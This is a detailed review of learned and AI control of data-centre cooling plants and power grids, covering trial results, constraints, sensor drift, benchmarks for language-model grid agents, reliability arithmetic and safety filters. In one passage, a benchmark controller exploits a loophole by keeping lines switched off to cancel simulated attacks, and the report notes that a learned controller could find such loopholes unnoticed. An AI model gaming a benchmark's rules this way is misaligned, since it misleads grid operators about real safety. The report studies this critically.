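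The reported saving in electricity per ton of cooling grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. A ton of cooling means removing about 3.5 kW of heat. A plant that had used 0.50 kW per ton would have used 0.44 at first and 0.35 by the end. Google credits the improvement to additional training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million in the same period. That is plausible, but the baseline was the site's performance before AI control, so different weather or maintenance could also have contributed.

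Outsiders could not check these claims. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2* (2018) noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, write that the 40 percent figure was criticised for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The paper they cite for this does not make that criticism, but the criticism is fair because both announcements were company blog posts without the data needed to repeat the calculation. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still calls the 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can save.

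*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018), the paper Jadhav and Liu cite, describes a separate live test in which Google researchers used a simple linear model to set the fans and water valves on a large server floor. The cost of running them fell by 6 to 9 percent. Jadhav and Liu give the saving as 17.9 percent, but that number comes from the cost function the controller was minimising, which only approximates the cost in dollars. The new controller ran for about a day in each configuration, compared with a week for the old one, and Lazic and colleagues say that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

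### How BCOOLER chooses an action

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system, BCOOLER, in much more detail. DeepMind and Google built it with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, to run the chiller plants of large buildings.

A chiller plant cools water and pumps it around a building. The chiller moves heat from this water into a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside release that heat into the air. Running the tower fans faster uses more electricity but makes the water in the second loop colder, so the chiller uses less. The best balance changes with the weather and the cooling load. The plant's conventional controller, a set of fixed rules, used a constant setpoint for the temperature of the water in the second loop.

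BCOOLER repeats the following steps every five minutes.

1. It reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, which engineers selected from the 176 available.
2. It generates about 100,000 candidate actions. Each is a combination of 12 settings, including the chillers' water temperatures, the pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use. All the candidates obey the rules on permitted settings, and most are close to the current settings.
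3. Ten neural networks predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes for each candidate. They also predict the highest or lowest value that each of 24 limited measurements will reach.
4. It removes every candidate predicted to break a limit. To be cautious, it first shifts each prediction towards the limit by one standard deviation of the ten networks' answers.
5. It adds one standard deviation to each remaining energy prediction and picks the candidate with the lowest result.
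6. The building management system runs its own safety checks and can change the command before passing it on.

The table shows steps 4 and 5 for three invented candidates, with a limit of 7.0°C on the supply water.

| Candidate | Predicted power | Predicted peak temperature | Temperature used for the check | Power used for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 5 kW | 6.9 ± 0.3°C | 7.2°C, removed | – |
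| B | 410 ± 30 kW | 6.6 ± 0.2°C | 6.8°C | 440 kW |
| C | 425 ± 5 kW | 6.5 ± 0.1°C | 6.6°C | 430 kW, chosen |

Candidate A has the lowest predicted power, but its predicted temperature is only just within the limit, and the margin is too small. B appears to use less power than C, but the networks' predictions for B differ, and the penalty guards against picking an action only because the networks overestimate its saving.

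In 5 percent of cases BCOOLER explores instead. It still removes the candidates that fail the temperature check, then subtracts the standard deviation from the predicted power, so B would score 380 kW and C 420 kW. It then chooses at random, favouring candidates with lower scores. Exploration uses some extra energy but provides data on the effects of unfamiliar actions. Engineers retrained the networks every day on the results.

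The engineers wrote fixed rules for how many chillers BCOOLER should run and left its other decisions to the networks. A chiller should not start and stop more than once every two hours, so choosing how many to run means looking much further ahead than 15 minutes.

### The trials at two sites

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER at a university and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each switch, because the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, so that a controller that ran on more of the cool days would not look more efficient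 than it was.

BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy than the conventional controllers at one site and 13 percent less at the other. These savings are smaller than Google's 30 or 40 percent, but they are better evidence because they come from comparing the two kinds of control at the same plant in the same weeks. Trane had already tuned the conventional controllers, so an average plant might save more.

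The savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads. On hot days with high loads, the equipment runs close to full capacity, so there is less to optimise. The percentage saving is therefore smallest on the days when a grid is most likely to need lower demand. Neither trial covered a full year. The cumulative saving grew over the period shown, but Luo and colleagues could not separate the effect of more training data from those of software fixes and cooler autumn weather.

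### Why nobody could list all the rules

Before the trials, engineers had to specify what BCOOLER must not do. After long discussions with Trane and the facility managers, they had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future measurements. The software can guarantee that it obeys a constraint on an action, such as a cap on a chiller's setpoint, because it controls the setpoint. Future measurements, such as the temperature of the supply water, also depend on the weather and the building, so the software can only predict whether they will stay within their limits.

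The managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they could not list every unacceptable situation in advance. They had never needed to, because a conventional controller makes the same few choices every day and so can comply with many unwritten rules. An optimiser that searches 100,000 combinations will try choices that the old controller never made, and only the written rules constrain it.

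Luo and colleagues considered penalising BCOOLER for each violation, but found it very hard to get suitable penalty values from the people who ran the plants. Some limits were also complicated. The upper limit on one temperature, for example, depended on a nested formula of six other quantities, some measured and others adjustable by the managers.

Some rules made sense separately but together could rule out every action. For example, one rule might require a second chiller whenever the load exceeds 400 tons, while another forbids restarting a chiller within two hours of stopping it. If the load passes 400 tons an hour after the second chiller stopped, no action satisfies both. When BCOOLER had no permitted actions left, it returned control to the conventional controller, and engineers worked with Trane to find the conflicting rules.

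The team found other faults by comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times, the conventional controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if the rules had allowed it. Some limits on measurements were so tight that both controllers broke them. BCOOLER stayed within the limits about as often as the conventional controller did, so the system already in use would also have failed a requirement of no violations.

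Most of these faults came from rules that were too strict. Such rules are easier to find than missing ones because they stop the controller or waste energy, and someone investigates. When a rule is missing, the controller reports a good saving and no violations, and the harm may appear only later, for example as extra wear on a pump. Comparing the two controllers can help find missing rules too, if engineers also ask why the old one never took an action that the new one often takes.

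### Drifting sensors and models that ignored the actions

Temperature sensors slowly lose their calibration. When only one chiller is running, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor on the shared supply pipe should show almost the same temperature. At the trial sites they sometimes differed, and the difference jumped when technicians recalibrated the chillers' sensors. The chillers also became less efficient as dirt and mineral deposits built up, then improved at once after cleaning. A model trained on last month's data could therefore be wrong the day after routine maintenance.

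Luo and colleagues present one of BCOOLER's responses to sensor drift as a success. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the one on the shared pipe, where the upper limit was 45°F (7.2°C). BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the shared sensor's reading to 45°F and avoided overcooling the water. This was the right choice if the shared sensor was accurate. But if that sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water in the shared pipe was at 47°F, above the limit. Finding out which sensor was wrong would take a third, regularly calibrated thermometer.

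A less obvious fault was that the early models often predicted the same energy use whatever the action, which made them useless for choosing between actions. The team had less than a year of historical data, all produced by the conventional controller, which kept many settings the same throughout. If a plant always supplies water at 44°F, its records cannot show how much energy it would use at 46°F. The models still scored well on ordinary tests because they could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the load.

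To detect this, the engineers wrote several dozen tests based on known behaviour of the plant. For instance, running two chillers takes more power than running one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The engineers changed one action at a time in the model's input and checked whether its prediction changed as expected. They came to rely mainly on the combined test score when deciding whether to deploy a new model.

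The engineers responded with two changes. They gave each part of the network only the measurements and actions relevant to its prediction. They also trained the network only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the conventional controller. These changes sometimes increased ordinary prediction error, but the engineers accepted this to get a model that responded correctly to the actions. The trials were too short to show how much each change contributed.

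Lazic and colleagues had found the same problem at Google. They trained one model on a week of routine data and another on three hours in which the software varied the fans and valves at random within a safe range. The controller's cost was about 7 percent lower with the second model, even though the first had 56 times as much data. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers still rarely connect a prediction's accuracy to the energy it saves.

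Useful data therefore has to come from trying different actions on a working plant, which carries some risk and takes time. A plant that records data every five minutes produces only about 300 samples a day, and the managers expected BCOOLER to match the old controller within a few weeks.

### Later live trials

Meta trained its cooling controller in a simulator instead of experimenting on live equipment, because a single miscalculation in a working data centre could cause a loss of power (Meta, 2022). According to *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (Meta, 2024), the simulator was a physics-based model of the company's buildings, and training started from real past conditions and added ones that had not yet occurred.

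Since 2021, the controller has directly set the supply of cooling air in one pilot region. Meta reports that the fans used 20 percent less energy on average and that water use fell by 4 percent, with temperatures always within specification. In 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres. These figures, like Google's, come from the company itself. The task was much narrower than BCOOLER's, because the controller chose a single setpoint while the permitted ranges of temperature and humidity stayed fixed.

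*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller tested in a commercial data centre in China. The controller set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms used by a large video website. The operator first let it control four units in each room, then six, and finally all of them (ten or eleven per room). It ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 without the temperature exceeding the limit.

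The controller learned entirely from 15 to 20 months of the old system's records, the kind of data that had misled BCOOLER's early models. To deal with this, Zhan and colleagues built physical knowledge into the model, including which cooling units affect which sensors. They also penalised actions that differed much from those in the records, which makes the controller safer but limits how far it can improve on past practice.

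The cooling units reportedly used 14 to 21 percent less energy per kWh used by the servers than under conventional controllers, which adjust each cooling unit separately. The figures of 20 and 21 percent come from autumn runs of about two days and one day, compared with two periods of about seven hours each under the old controllers in May. Six-day runs in September gave 16 percent in both rooms, which is probably the better estimate. The cooling units also use little power. In the first room, their consumption fell from about 4.3 to 3.4 kWh for every 100 kWh used by the servers, so even the best result saved less than 1 percent of the room's electricity.

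The figure leaves out the chillers that supply the cold water. The learned controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further, which could have shifted some of the work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found no noticeable change in the speed of the water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water. This is reassuring, but each check lasted only about two days, and a meter on the chillers would have tested for the shift more directly.

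The table shows how much the live results differ in what they measure.

| Live trial | What fell | Reported reduction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | Cooling energy | 40% | The same site without recommendations |
| Gamble and Gao | Energy per ton of cooling | 12%, later about 30% | Performance before AI control |
| Lazic and colleagues | Cost of cooling the server floor | 6–9% | A week under the old controllers |
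| Luo and colleagues | Chiller-plant energy | 9% and 13% | Alternate days, matched for weather and load |
| Meta | Supply-fan energy | 20% | The previous control system |
| Zhan and colleagues | Energy of air-cooling units per unit of server energy | 14–21% | Selected periods with similar server load |

A 20 percent cut in fan energy may save less electricity than a 9 percent cut across a whole chiller plant, so ranking these systems by percentage saved would be a mistake.

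### Results from simulation

Many other published savings come only from simulations. In *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) reported a 22 percent improvement over the controller built into a widely used building simulator. Jadhav and Liu modelled the water cooling of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Using a conventional optimiser rather than a learned controller, they found a possible saving of 30.1 percent, or 27.8 percent when they limited how quickly the equipment could change its settings.

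That model matched a year of operating data closely. But much of the saving exists because Frontier's pumps run at fixed speeds and circulate 2.9 times the minimum safe flow. A much simpler controller that adjusted the flow to the load might achieve a good part of it. Jadhav and Liu also see an advantage in using the same equations to choose the settings and to predict the result. This is consistent, but an error in the equations would affect both, and the simulation could not reveal it.

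In a small experiment, Zhan and colleagues built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, set a limit of 22°C and ran several control methods for six hours at each of three server loads. Two of the learned methods used less energy but let the room exceed the limit. *Transforming Cooling Optimization for Green Data Center via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had reported that one of them, CCA, achieved savings of about 11 percent in simulation and 15 percent on recorded data from a Singapore supercomputing centre. Zhan and colleagues were testing a rival method on different equipment, so their result doesn't show that CCA would fail everywhere. It does show that savings in simulation are little evidence that a controller will respect a real temperature limit.

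The 2026 survey similarly concludes that, in learned cooling control generally, the algorithms have become more sophisticated faster than the evidence from deployments has grown.

### What made cooling manageable

The live systems had several advantages that a power grid often lacks, the first of which is time. If a cooling loop holds 50 tonnes of water and a poor decision leaves the plant 100 kW short of cooling, the water warms by about 0.14°C before the next decision five minutes later, so the controller or a person can correct the mistake. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, the final collapse took less than 90 seconds. But some cooling failures leave less time. If the same loop lost 1,000 kW of cooling, the water would warm by 1.4°C in five minutes, and the air in a crowded server room can heat up even faster.

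It also helped that each plant had a single owner or manager, who set the objective, approved the constraints and could stop the trial. A data-centre company both receives the savings and pays for any damaged servers. Savings and risks were less closely matched in the commercial building, where residents and a clinic depended on cooling that someone else managed. This is one reason to set comfort limits and not rely on the energy bill alone.

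The most important limits were on quantities that sensors can measure directly, such as temperature, pressure and flow, so a violation was visible within minutes if the sensors were accurate. It was therefore reasonable to rely on predictions backed by monitoring, without the stronger mathematical guarantees that methods such as barrier conditions aim to provide.

Finally, every plant already had a conventional controller that could run it. At Trane's sites, this controller took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action, and staff had to switch the AI back on by hand. The alternating-day design also tested this fallback every other day. Operators of a plant that runs under AI control all year would need to schedule regular days under the old controller to make sure that it still works and that they still know how to run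 it.

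## Learned control of power networks

Transmission networks lack most of the features that made it reasonable to let learned controllers experiment on chiller plants. Researchers have therefore developed learned control for networks almost entirely in simulation, where a blackout harms nobody.

### Why networks are harder than cooling plants

In the earlier cooling example, a poor decision warmed the water by only 0.14°C before the next decision. But when a power line fails, its flow moves to the remaining lines almost at once. If one of three identical parallel lines fails while each is carrying 80 MW, the other two carry 120 MW each, above their safe limit of 100 MW. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) tests a controller on a simulated grid where a line disconnects if it stays overloaded for more than three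 five-minute steps in a row, or immediately if its load exceeds twice the limit. Under those rules, the controller has about 15 minutes to relieve the two lines before both disconnect. If a fault takes out one of them sooner, the last line carries 240 MW and disconnects immediately.

The safe states of a network also do not form a convex set, which means that a state between two safe ones can be unsafe. Chilled water is simpler, because if 6°C and 7°C are acceptable, so is every temperature in between. In a network, the voltage at a bus may have its normal magnitude in two safe states but run 30 degrees ahead of the reference bus in one and 30 degrees behind it in the other. A neural network that averaged the two, component by component, would predict a voltage 13 percent below normal, which is too low for most grids. Switches cause a similar difficulty, because a line cannot be half connected.

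The equations that relate power to voltage can have several solutions for the same network and demand, so a method that improves its answer step by step may stop at a solution that is the best only among those nearby. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (Ergür, Lindberg and Miller, 2026) reports that the largest realistic network for which anyone has provably found every solution had 20 nodes.

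Live experiments are rarely acceptable on power grids. BCOOLER, the chiller-plant controller, tried unfamiliar actions in 5 percent of its decisions. A grid controller that made a decision every five minutes and experimented at the same rate would do so about 14 times a day on a system that serves millions of people. Ergür and colleagues list safety limits, the amount of data needed and rare but critical emergencies as the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real grids.

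### Neural networks that imitate a solver

The dispatch problem described earlier becomes harder when it includes voltage and reactive power. Engineers call this version AC optimal power flow. Solving it takes much longer, so researchers train neural networks to reproduce a solver's answers.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) compared two designs of neural network trained to approximate a solver's answers for four test grids of 57 to 793 buses. For each grid, they generated 55,000 patterns of demand, with every load between 60 and 100 percent of its nominal value. They used 40,000 patterns for training, 10,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. Training reduces the squared difference between the neural network's answer and the solver's, plus penalties for broken limits.

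| | Predicts generator settings | Predicts voltages |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Useful and reactive power drawn by each load | The same |
| Output | Power and voltage setpoint of each generator | Voltage at every bus |
| Remaining work | A power-flow program calculates the rest of the state | Direct formulas give the flows and generator outputs |
| Speed gain over the solver | 40 to 140 times | 6,780 to 60,397 times |
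| Supply matches demand | Exactly | Approximately |

Both designs produced dispatches that cost at most 4.2 percent more than those from PyPower, an open-source solver. On a grid that spends $1 million an hour on generation, a 4.2 percent overspend would be $42,000 an hour. An operator who has time to run the ordinary solver should still do so. The designs' speed is more useful for studies that need thousands of dispatches, such as testing tomorrow's plan against many possible patterns of wind and demand.

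Another weakness of the faster design is that its predicted voltages may imply slightly more or less demand than customers actually have. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1 percent across the system, which would be 132 MW on the 793-bus grid, with its nominal load of 13,218 MW. They also measure the error at each bus, because 50 MW too much at one bus cancels 50 MW too little at another in the system total.

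Violations of the limits were small on average, but the largest in the test set were sometimes serious. In the worst cases on the 118- and 300-bus grids, the voltage-predicting networks violated generator limits by a wide margin. The other design violated line limits on the 118-bus grid.

A test set of 5,000 patterns is also unlikely to contain the worst case. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads, and setting each to its lowest or highest value already gives about 6 × 10²⁹ patterns. The sampled loads tended to rise and fall together, so the test contained few patterns with high demand in one district and low demand in the next.

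Giraud and colleagues therefore used verification software to calculate an upper bound on each violation over the whole range of demand. These bounds were larger than the worst violations in the test set. Penalising the worst case during training reduced them considerably. In the networks that predict generator settings, the bound on excess generator output fell by at least 55 percent. The bound on generator voltage violations fell to zero on the 118-bus grid and to at most 10 percent of nominal voltage on the others. That is still large, because many grids allow voltage to deviate by only 5 or 10 percent. The actual worst violations may be smaller than the bounds, since the software stops searching after a set time and reports the tightest bound it has proved.

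The bounds also apply only to the power network as it was during training. Neither design takes the status of the lines as an input. If a line fails and demand stays the same, the neural network will output the same dispatch as before, much like the dispatch program with the outdated estimate in the two-circuit example.

This study measures the size of violations but not the share of dispatches that would break a limit, which an operator would also want to know. All four grids were benchmark models. The closest test on real data is GENCO's, which used a year of recorded operation from Hydro-Québec, but GENCO estimates power flows and does not choose the dispatch.

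### Reinforcement learning that reconfigures a network

Operators can relieve an overloaded line without changing any generator's output. Many substations have two busbars, which are conductors that join the lines meeting there. Moving some lines from one busbar to the other changes the paths the power can take. Choosing an arrangement is difficult because there are so many. Even a 14-bus test grid has 405 possible switching actions, or 203 after removing mirror images (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026, *Learning to Run Power Networks*).

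Researchers usually train such controllers in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator. The controller receives the state of the grid and chooses an action. The simulator then calculates the new power flows and advances five minutes. The run ends early if the grid collapses. The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held from 2019 to 2023, used this kind of simulation to compare controllers.

The first winners limited what the learned part had to do by removing duplicate actions, intervening only when a line was close to its limit, and simulating the most promising actions before choosing one. The 2022 winner adapted AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches ahead through sequences of moves. Several entries that used no reinforcement learning also finished in the top three.

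Results from 2026 include a third simulated study, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*.

| Study | Test grid | Best controller | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 buses, 28-day runs | Survived 98.43% of steps | 91.80% for another learned controller, 10.5% with no action |
| Zhang and colleagues | 118 buses | Survived 357 steps, about 30 hours | 92 steps for standard reinforcement learning |
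| Krame Kadurha and colleagues | 118 buses, one-week runs | Completed 706 of 764 local runs | 152 with no action |

The 98.43 percent averages the best point reached in each of four training runs, which tends to overstate the method's performance. It is also the share of time steps survived, not of runs completed, and the average run lost 127 of its 8,064 steps. If the failed runs collapsed halfway through on average, about one run in 32 ended in a blackout, or one blackout every two and a half years of operation.

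Search may also contribute more to performance than learning does. When Zetto and colleagues removed all learned guidance and let the program search ahead in the simulator, it still survived 7,220 steps, or about 90 percent. A simple reward for survival worked best, while a reward that combined several aims reached only 4,484 steps.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues went further and used no learned decision rule in their final controller. It takes candidate actions from a library of 907 substation arrangements, a quick estimate of what happens if a line is opened, and an optimiser that adjusts generators and batteries. It then simulates each candidate for ten minutes and chooses the one that best combines low congestion, little wasted renewable power and small changes to the generators. In the competition's final test, it completed 189 of 208 weeks, a failure rate of 9 percent.

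The simulated check seems to matter a great deal. An existing optimiser running alone completed only 70 of the 764 local weeks, fewer than taking no action, mostly because it led to generator adjustments that were impossible to carry out. The same optimiser helped inside the full controller, which simulates its proposals first, and removing the optimiser reduced the completed weeks from 706 to 631.

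Krame Kadurha and colleagues found no detectable benefit from using learned models to propose actions, rank them or choose them directly. The model that proposed actions brought no measurable gain, the best ranking model only matched the hand-written formula, and the model that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. The researchers note that these results apply to the models they tested and do not rule out learned control in general.

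Part of the controller's success came from a rule of the benchmark. The simulator attacks selected lines in each region, but cancels an attack if any of those lines is already out of service. The controller therefore kept one line per region switched off when it could. With this trick, it faced 62 attacks over the 764 weeks. When the researchers disabled the trick, it faced 2,378 attacks and still completed 679 weeks. On a real grid, switching off a line in each region would give up spare capacity without preventing storm damage. Krame Kadurha and colleagues report the trick openly, but a learned controller might have found the same loophole without anyone noticing.

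None of these three controllers ran on a real network, but tools that give switching advice have come closer to practical use. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) cites a 2024 conference paper on GridOptions, a tool for "real-world day-ahead congestion management". Planning a day ahead gives people hours to review a proposal.

### What a weighted safety term gives up

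Hard limits make reinforcement learning difficult. If every unsafe action simply counts as infeasible, the controller cannot learn which of two bad actions was closer to safe. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the limits with a graded safety cost during training:

safety cost = 0.9 × share of buses outside voltage limits + 0.1 × share of lines overloaded

This gives the controller more to learn from, but it ignores how large each violation is. Two lines at 101 percent of their limits count as twice as bad as one line at 160 percent, so if nothing else differed, a controller trained on this formula would choose the single severe overload. The formula also averages over time, so ten dangerous minutes barely change the result for an otherwise calm week. And because training weighs safety against reward, a large enough gain in reward can outweigh a violation, as happened with the $10 penalty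 for missing reserve.

The weights are easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues give voltage a weight of 0.9 in training but overloads a weight of 0.9 in the final score. As described, their penalty on the controller's choices would never take effect, because it applies only when the predicted safety cost exceeds 1, and the model that predicts this cost can only produce values below 1. The code may differ from the description, and the safety prediction could still influence training indirectly, but an operator would need to settle this before relying on the word "safe".

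Their results need similar care. On a 36-bus grid, overloads occurred in 0.82 percent of steps with their method, compared with 2.49 percent with standard reinforcement learning. A baseline guided by physical rules of thumb had a lower rate, 0.45 percent, but its grid collapsed much earlier. The rate covers only the steps before a collapse, so a controller that loses the grid quickly can still have a low one. The reported average survival of 1,028 steps is also longer than the stated test runs of 864 steps, and some of the baselines' safety scores do not follow from the paper's formula.

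It is better to keep violations separate from the reward and cap them. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine test problems that work this way, including unit commitment and grid batteries. The learning algorithms tested coped with some problems and showed fundamental limitations on others. The cap usually applies to the expected total violation, which still allows rare disasters. For example, a cap averaging one unit of violation per run is met if 99 runs have none and one run has 100. Limits that must hold every time therefore need a separate check on each action.

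### Language-model agents that call grid software

A language-model agent can leave the physical calculations to other programs. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) describes a simple agent of this kind for local distribution grids. The model has three tools, which read a file, write a file describing the grid, and run a simulator. The simulator returns only a list of the available results, and the agent must look up the specific lines it needs, so each reported number can be traced to its source. The agent continues until it submits an answer or reaches a maximum number of steps.

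Models with good tools have high success rates on routine tasks. *GridMind* (2025) reports that every model it tested succeeded at optimal power flow on a 118-bus grid. *PowerDAG* (2026) tested an agent on 150 requests for distribution-grid analysis. The agent was right the first time on 98.00 percent of requests with GPT-5.5, 97.33 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.67 percent with the smaller Qwen3.6-27B. The strongest alternative set-up scored 2 to 21 percentage points lower, depending on the model.

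*PowerDAG* supervises each tool call as the agent makes it, to catch errors such as silent tool failures. These happen when the agent calls a tool before completing a step that the tool depends on. For example, an agent might connect a new solar farm in the model and then read the voltages without running the power flow again. The voltages would look normal but describe the grid before the change.

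Trashchenkov (2026) points out in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* that an agent can justify a relay setting eloquently and still get it wrong, or write a sensible-looking restoration plan that disconnects the wrong line. The benchmark ignores the agent's explanation and recalculates the result in 41 families of tasks. The strongest agents scored near the maximum, and a smaller open model scored lower. The tasks are compact, and none of the checks yet uses a full grid simulator. When every agent failed a task, the benchmark was sometimes at fault.

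For a control room, the worst error is to call a dangerous situation safe. If an agent examines possible line failures and misses the one that would cause a cascade, operators have no reason to prepare for it. A false alarm only wastes their time. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes an extra penalty for false reports of safety, and a separate score for dangerous cases that the agent reports with supporting evidence from the simulator.

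*RestoreBench* (2026) tested seven language models on grids of 118 and 89 buses where the power-flow calculation fails to reach a solution. The agent has to find out why and repair the case. Agents with tools generally did better than a plain chatbot. Teams of agents often cost more and took longer than a single agent, without consistently beating it.

*RestoreBench* ran each combination of model, set-up and case only once, partly because the whole evaluation cost about $978. It therefore cannot show whether an agent would give the same answer again, and published figures on this seem to be rare for grid tasks. Repeat runs matter because language models choose their words partly at random. If attempts were independent, an agent that solves a case 95 percent of the time would solve it ten times in a row only 60 percent of the time.

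Trashchenkov describes work on such agents as almost entirely experimental. None of the tests above involved a live grid.

### What average reliability means at this pace

The controller in the earlier example was right in 99.9 percent of its five-minute intervals and still made about 105 errors a year. At 98 percent, the best score in the *PowerDAG* test, it would make about 2,100 a year, or one every four hours. The harm depends heavily on when the errors happen.

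Suppose the grid is under stress for 100 hours a year, or 1,200 of the 105,120 intervals. In calm hours, spare capacity absorbs most mistakes, and one error in 10,000 causes an outage, compared with one in 50 in stressed hours. These chances are invented, but other plausible values would give a similar comparison.

| | Errors spread evenly | All errors in stressed hours |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in calm hours | 104 | 0 |
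| Errors in stressed hours | About 1 | 105 |
| Accuracy in stressed hours | 99.9% | 91% |
| Expected outages | One in 29 years | Two a year |

Both controllers have the same average accuracy, but one causes about 60 times as many outages as the other. Errors are likely to cluster in stressed hours, because those hours are rare in training data and are also when the best action lies closest to a limit.

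Errors may also occur in a row, because conditions change little in five minutes and a controller that misjudges one interval is likely to misjudge the next. In the simulated grid described earlier, a line disconnects only if a moderate overload lasts more than three steps. If each error causes a moderate overload, 105 isolated errors would disconnect no lines, but 105 errors in runs of four could disconnect 26.

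The competition results show how misleading a per-decision success rate can be. The controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues made roughly 400,000 decisions in the final test, and 19 runs ended in collapse. Although 99.995 percent of its decisions passed without a collapse, the grid collapsed about once every 11 weeks. A real grid would face deliberate attacks far less often than the benchmark grid, so this figure does not predict how often one would collapse.

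Ordinary test sets are too small to show whether a learned controller is safe. Even 5,000 tests without an error would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.06 percent. That limit allows up to 63 errors a year, and it holds only if the tests resemble the conditions the controller will meet. A more useful test would report results for stressed hours separately and include many more of those hours than an average year contains.

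### The case for wider use

The best argument for these tools is that people cannot examine enough options in the time available. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 140 transmission control centres in the United States process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. The library of 907 substation arrangements for the 118-bus grid allows about 400,000 combinations of two. An operator with 15 minutes to relieve an overload can consider only a few of them and will probably rely on remedies that have worked before. Software can find an unfamiliar switching action that avoids paying for more expensive generation or cutting customers off.

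Faster search can leave time for supervision. In the competition, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller made 99 percent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. That would leave almost all of the five-minute interval for another program to check the proposal, and often for an operator to look at it.

Todd Hay of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory argues that people cannot keep up with data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds, AZoM reports. That is true, but a controller that needs most of a second is also too slow, and a language model that makes several tool calls is slower still. Relays and other local devices have to handle changes that fast. Hay wants tools that sort the data so that a person can make an informed decision.

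It is still unclear how much better the software's choices would be than an operator's. The three network-control studies compare their controllers with other software or with taking no action. Taking no action is a weak baseline because real operators do intervene. A fairer comparison would give experienced operators the same simulated emergencies, with and without the software's suggestions, and count the overloads and outages in each case.

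## Checks between the controller and the equipment

A learned controller that chooses well on average will still occasionally propose a dangerous action. Engineers can place a separate program, called a safety filter, between the controller and the equipment to pass, change or block each proposed action. The filter does not depend on how the controller chose the action, so the same filter can check a neural network, an optimiser or a language-model agent.

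| Check | What goes in | What it computes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Proposed action and the limits on actions | The nearest permitted action | The action itself obeys the stated limits |
| Shield | Proposed action, state estimate and simulator | The predicted result | No predicted violation during the simulated period, if a safe replacement exists |
| Barrier condition | Proposed action, current state and a model with a known maximum error | How fast the system may approach a limit | The system never crosses the limit, as long as the assumptions hold |
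| Fallback switch | Warning signs from the system or the main controller | Which controller acts next | The system is as safe as the fallback can make it from that moment |

Many systems combine several of these, as Google did among its eight safety mechanisms for data-centre cooling.

### Projection onto the nearest permitted action

The simplest projection limits each setting to a range. If chilled water may not go below 6°C, a proposed setpoint of 5°C becomes 6°C. When a limit links several settings, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. It looks for the values aᵢ that obey all the limits and minimise

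Σ (aᵢ − pᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the value that the controller proposed for setting i.

In the earlier two-generator example, demand was 150 MW and the line from the cheaper generator A could carry 100 MW. If a controller proposes 105 MW from A and 45 MW from B, projection changes this to the nearest permitted dispatch, 100 and 50 MW, which is also the cheapest safe one. But if the controller proposes 70 and 80 MW, projection changes nothing because that dispatch obeys every limit, even though it costs 15 percent more than the cheapest safe dispatch.

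Which setting is "nearest" depends on the units used. A filter that treats a change of 1°C as equal to a change of one litre per second will adjust temperatures and flows in proportions that nobody intended, so engineers have to scale the settings first. Switches are harder to handle because the filter may have to compare many combinations of open and closed.

Projection limits a controller's actions but does not control all their consequences. Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, built it into a learned controller for soft open points, electronic devices that move power between neighbouring parts of a local network. The projection keeps each device within its capacity and ensures that the power leaving it equals the power entering it minus losses. It cannot keep the network's voltages within range, because they also depend on how much power customers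 use and solar panels produce.

### Shields that simulate an action first

A shield tests the proposed action in a simulator, starting from the current state estimate. If the simulated system violates a limit, the shield blocks the action and sends a replacement. This method suits switching decisions because the shield only has to test one action at a time.

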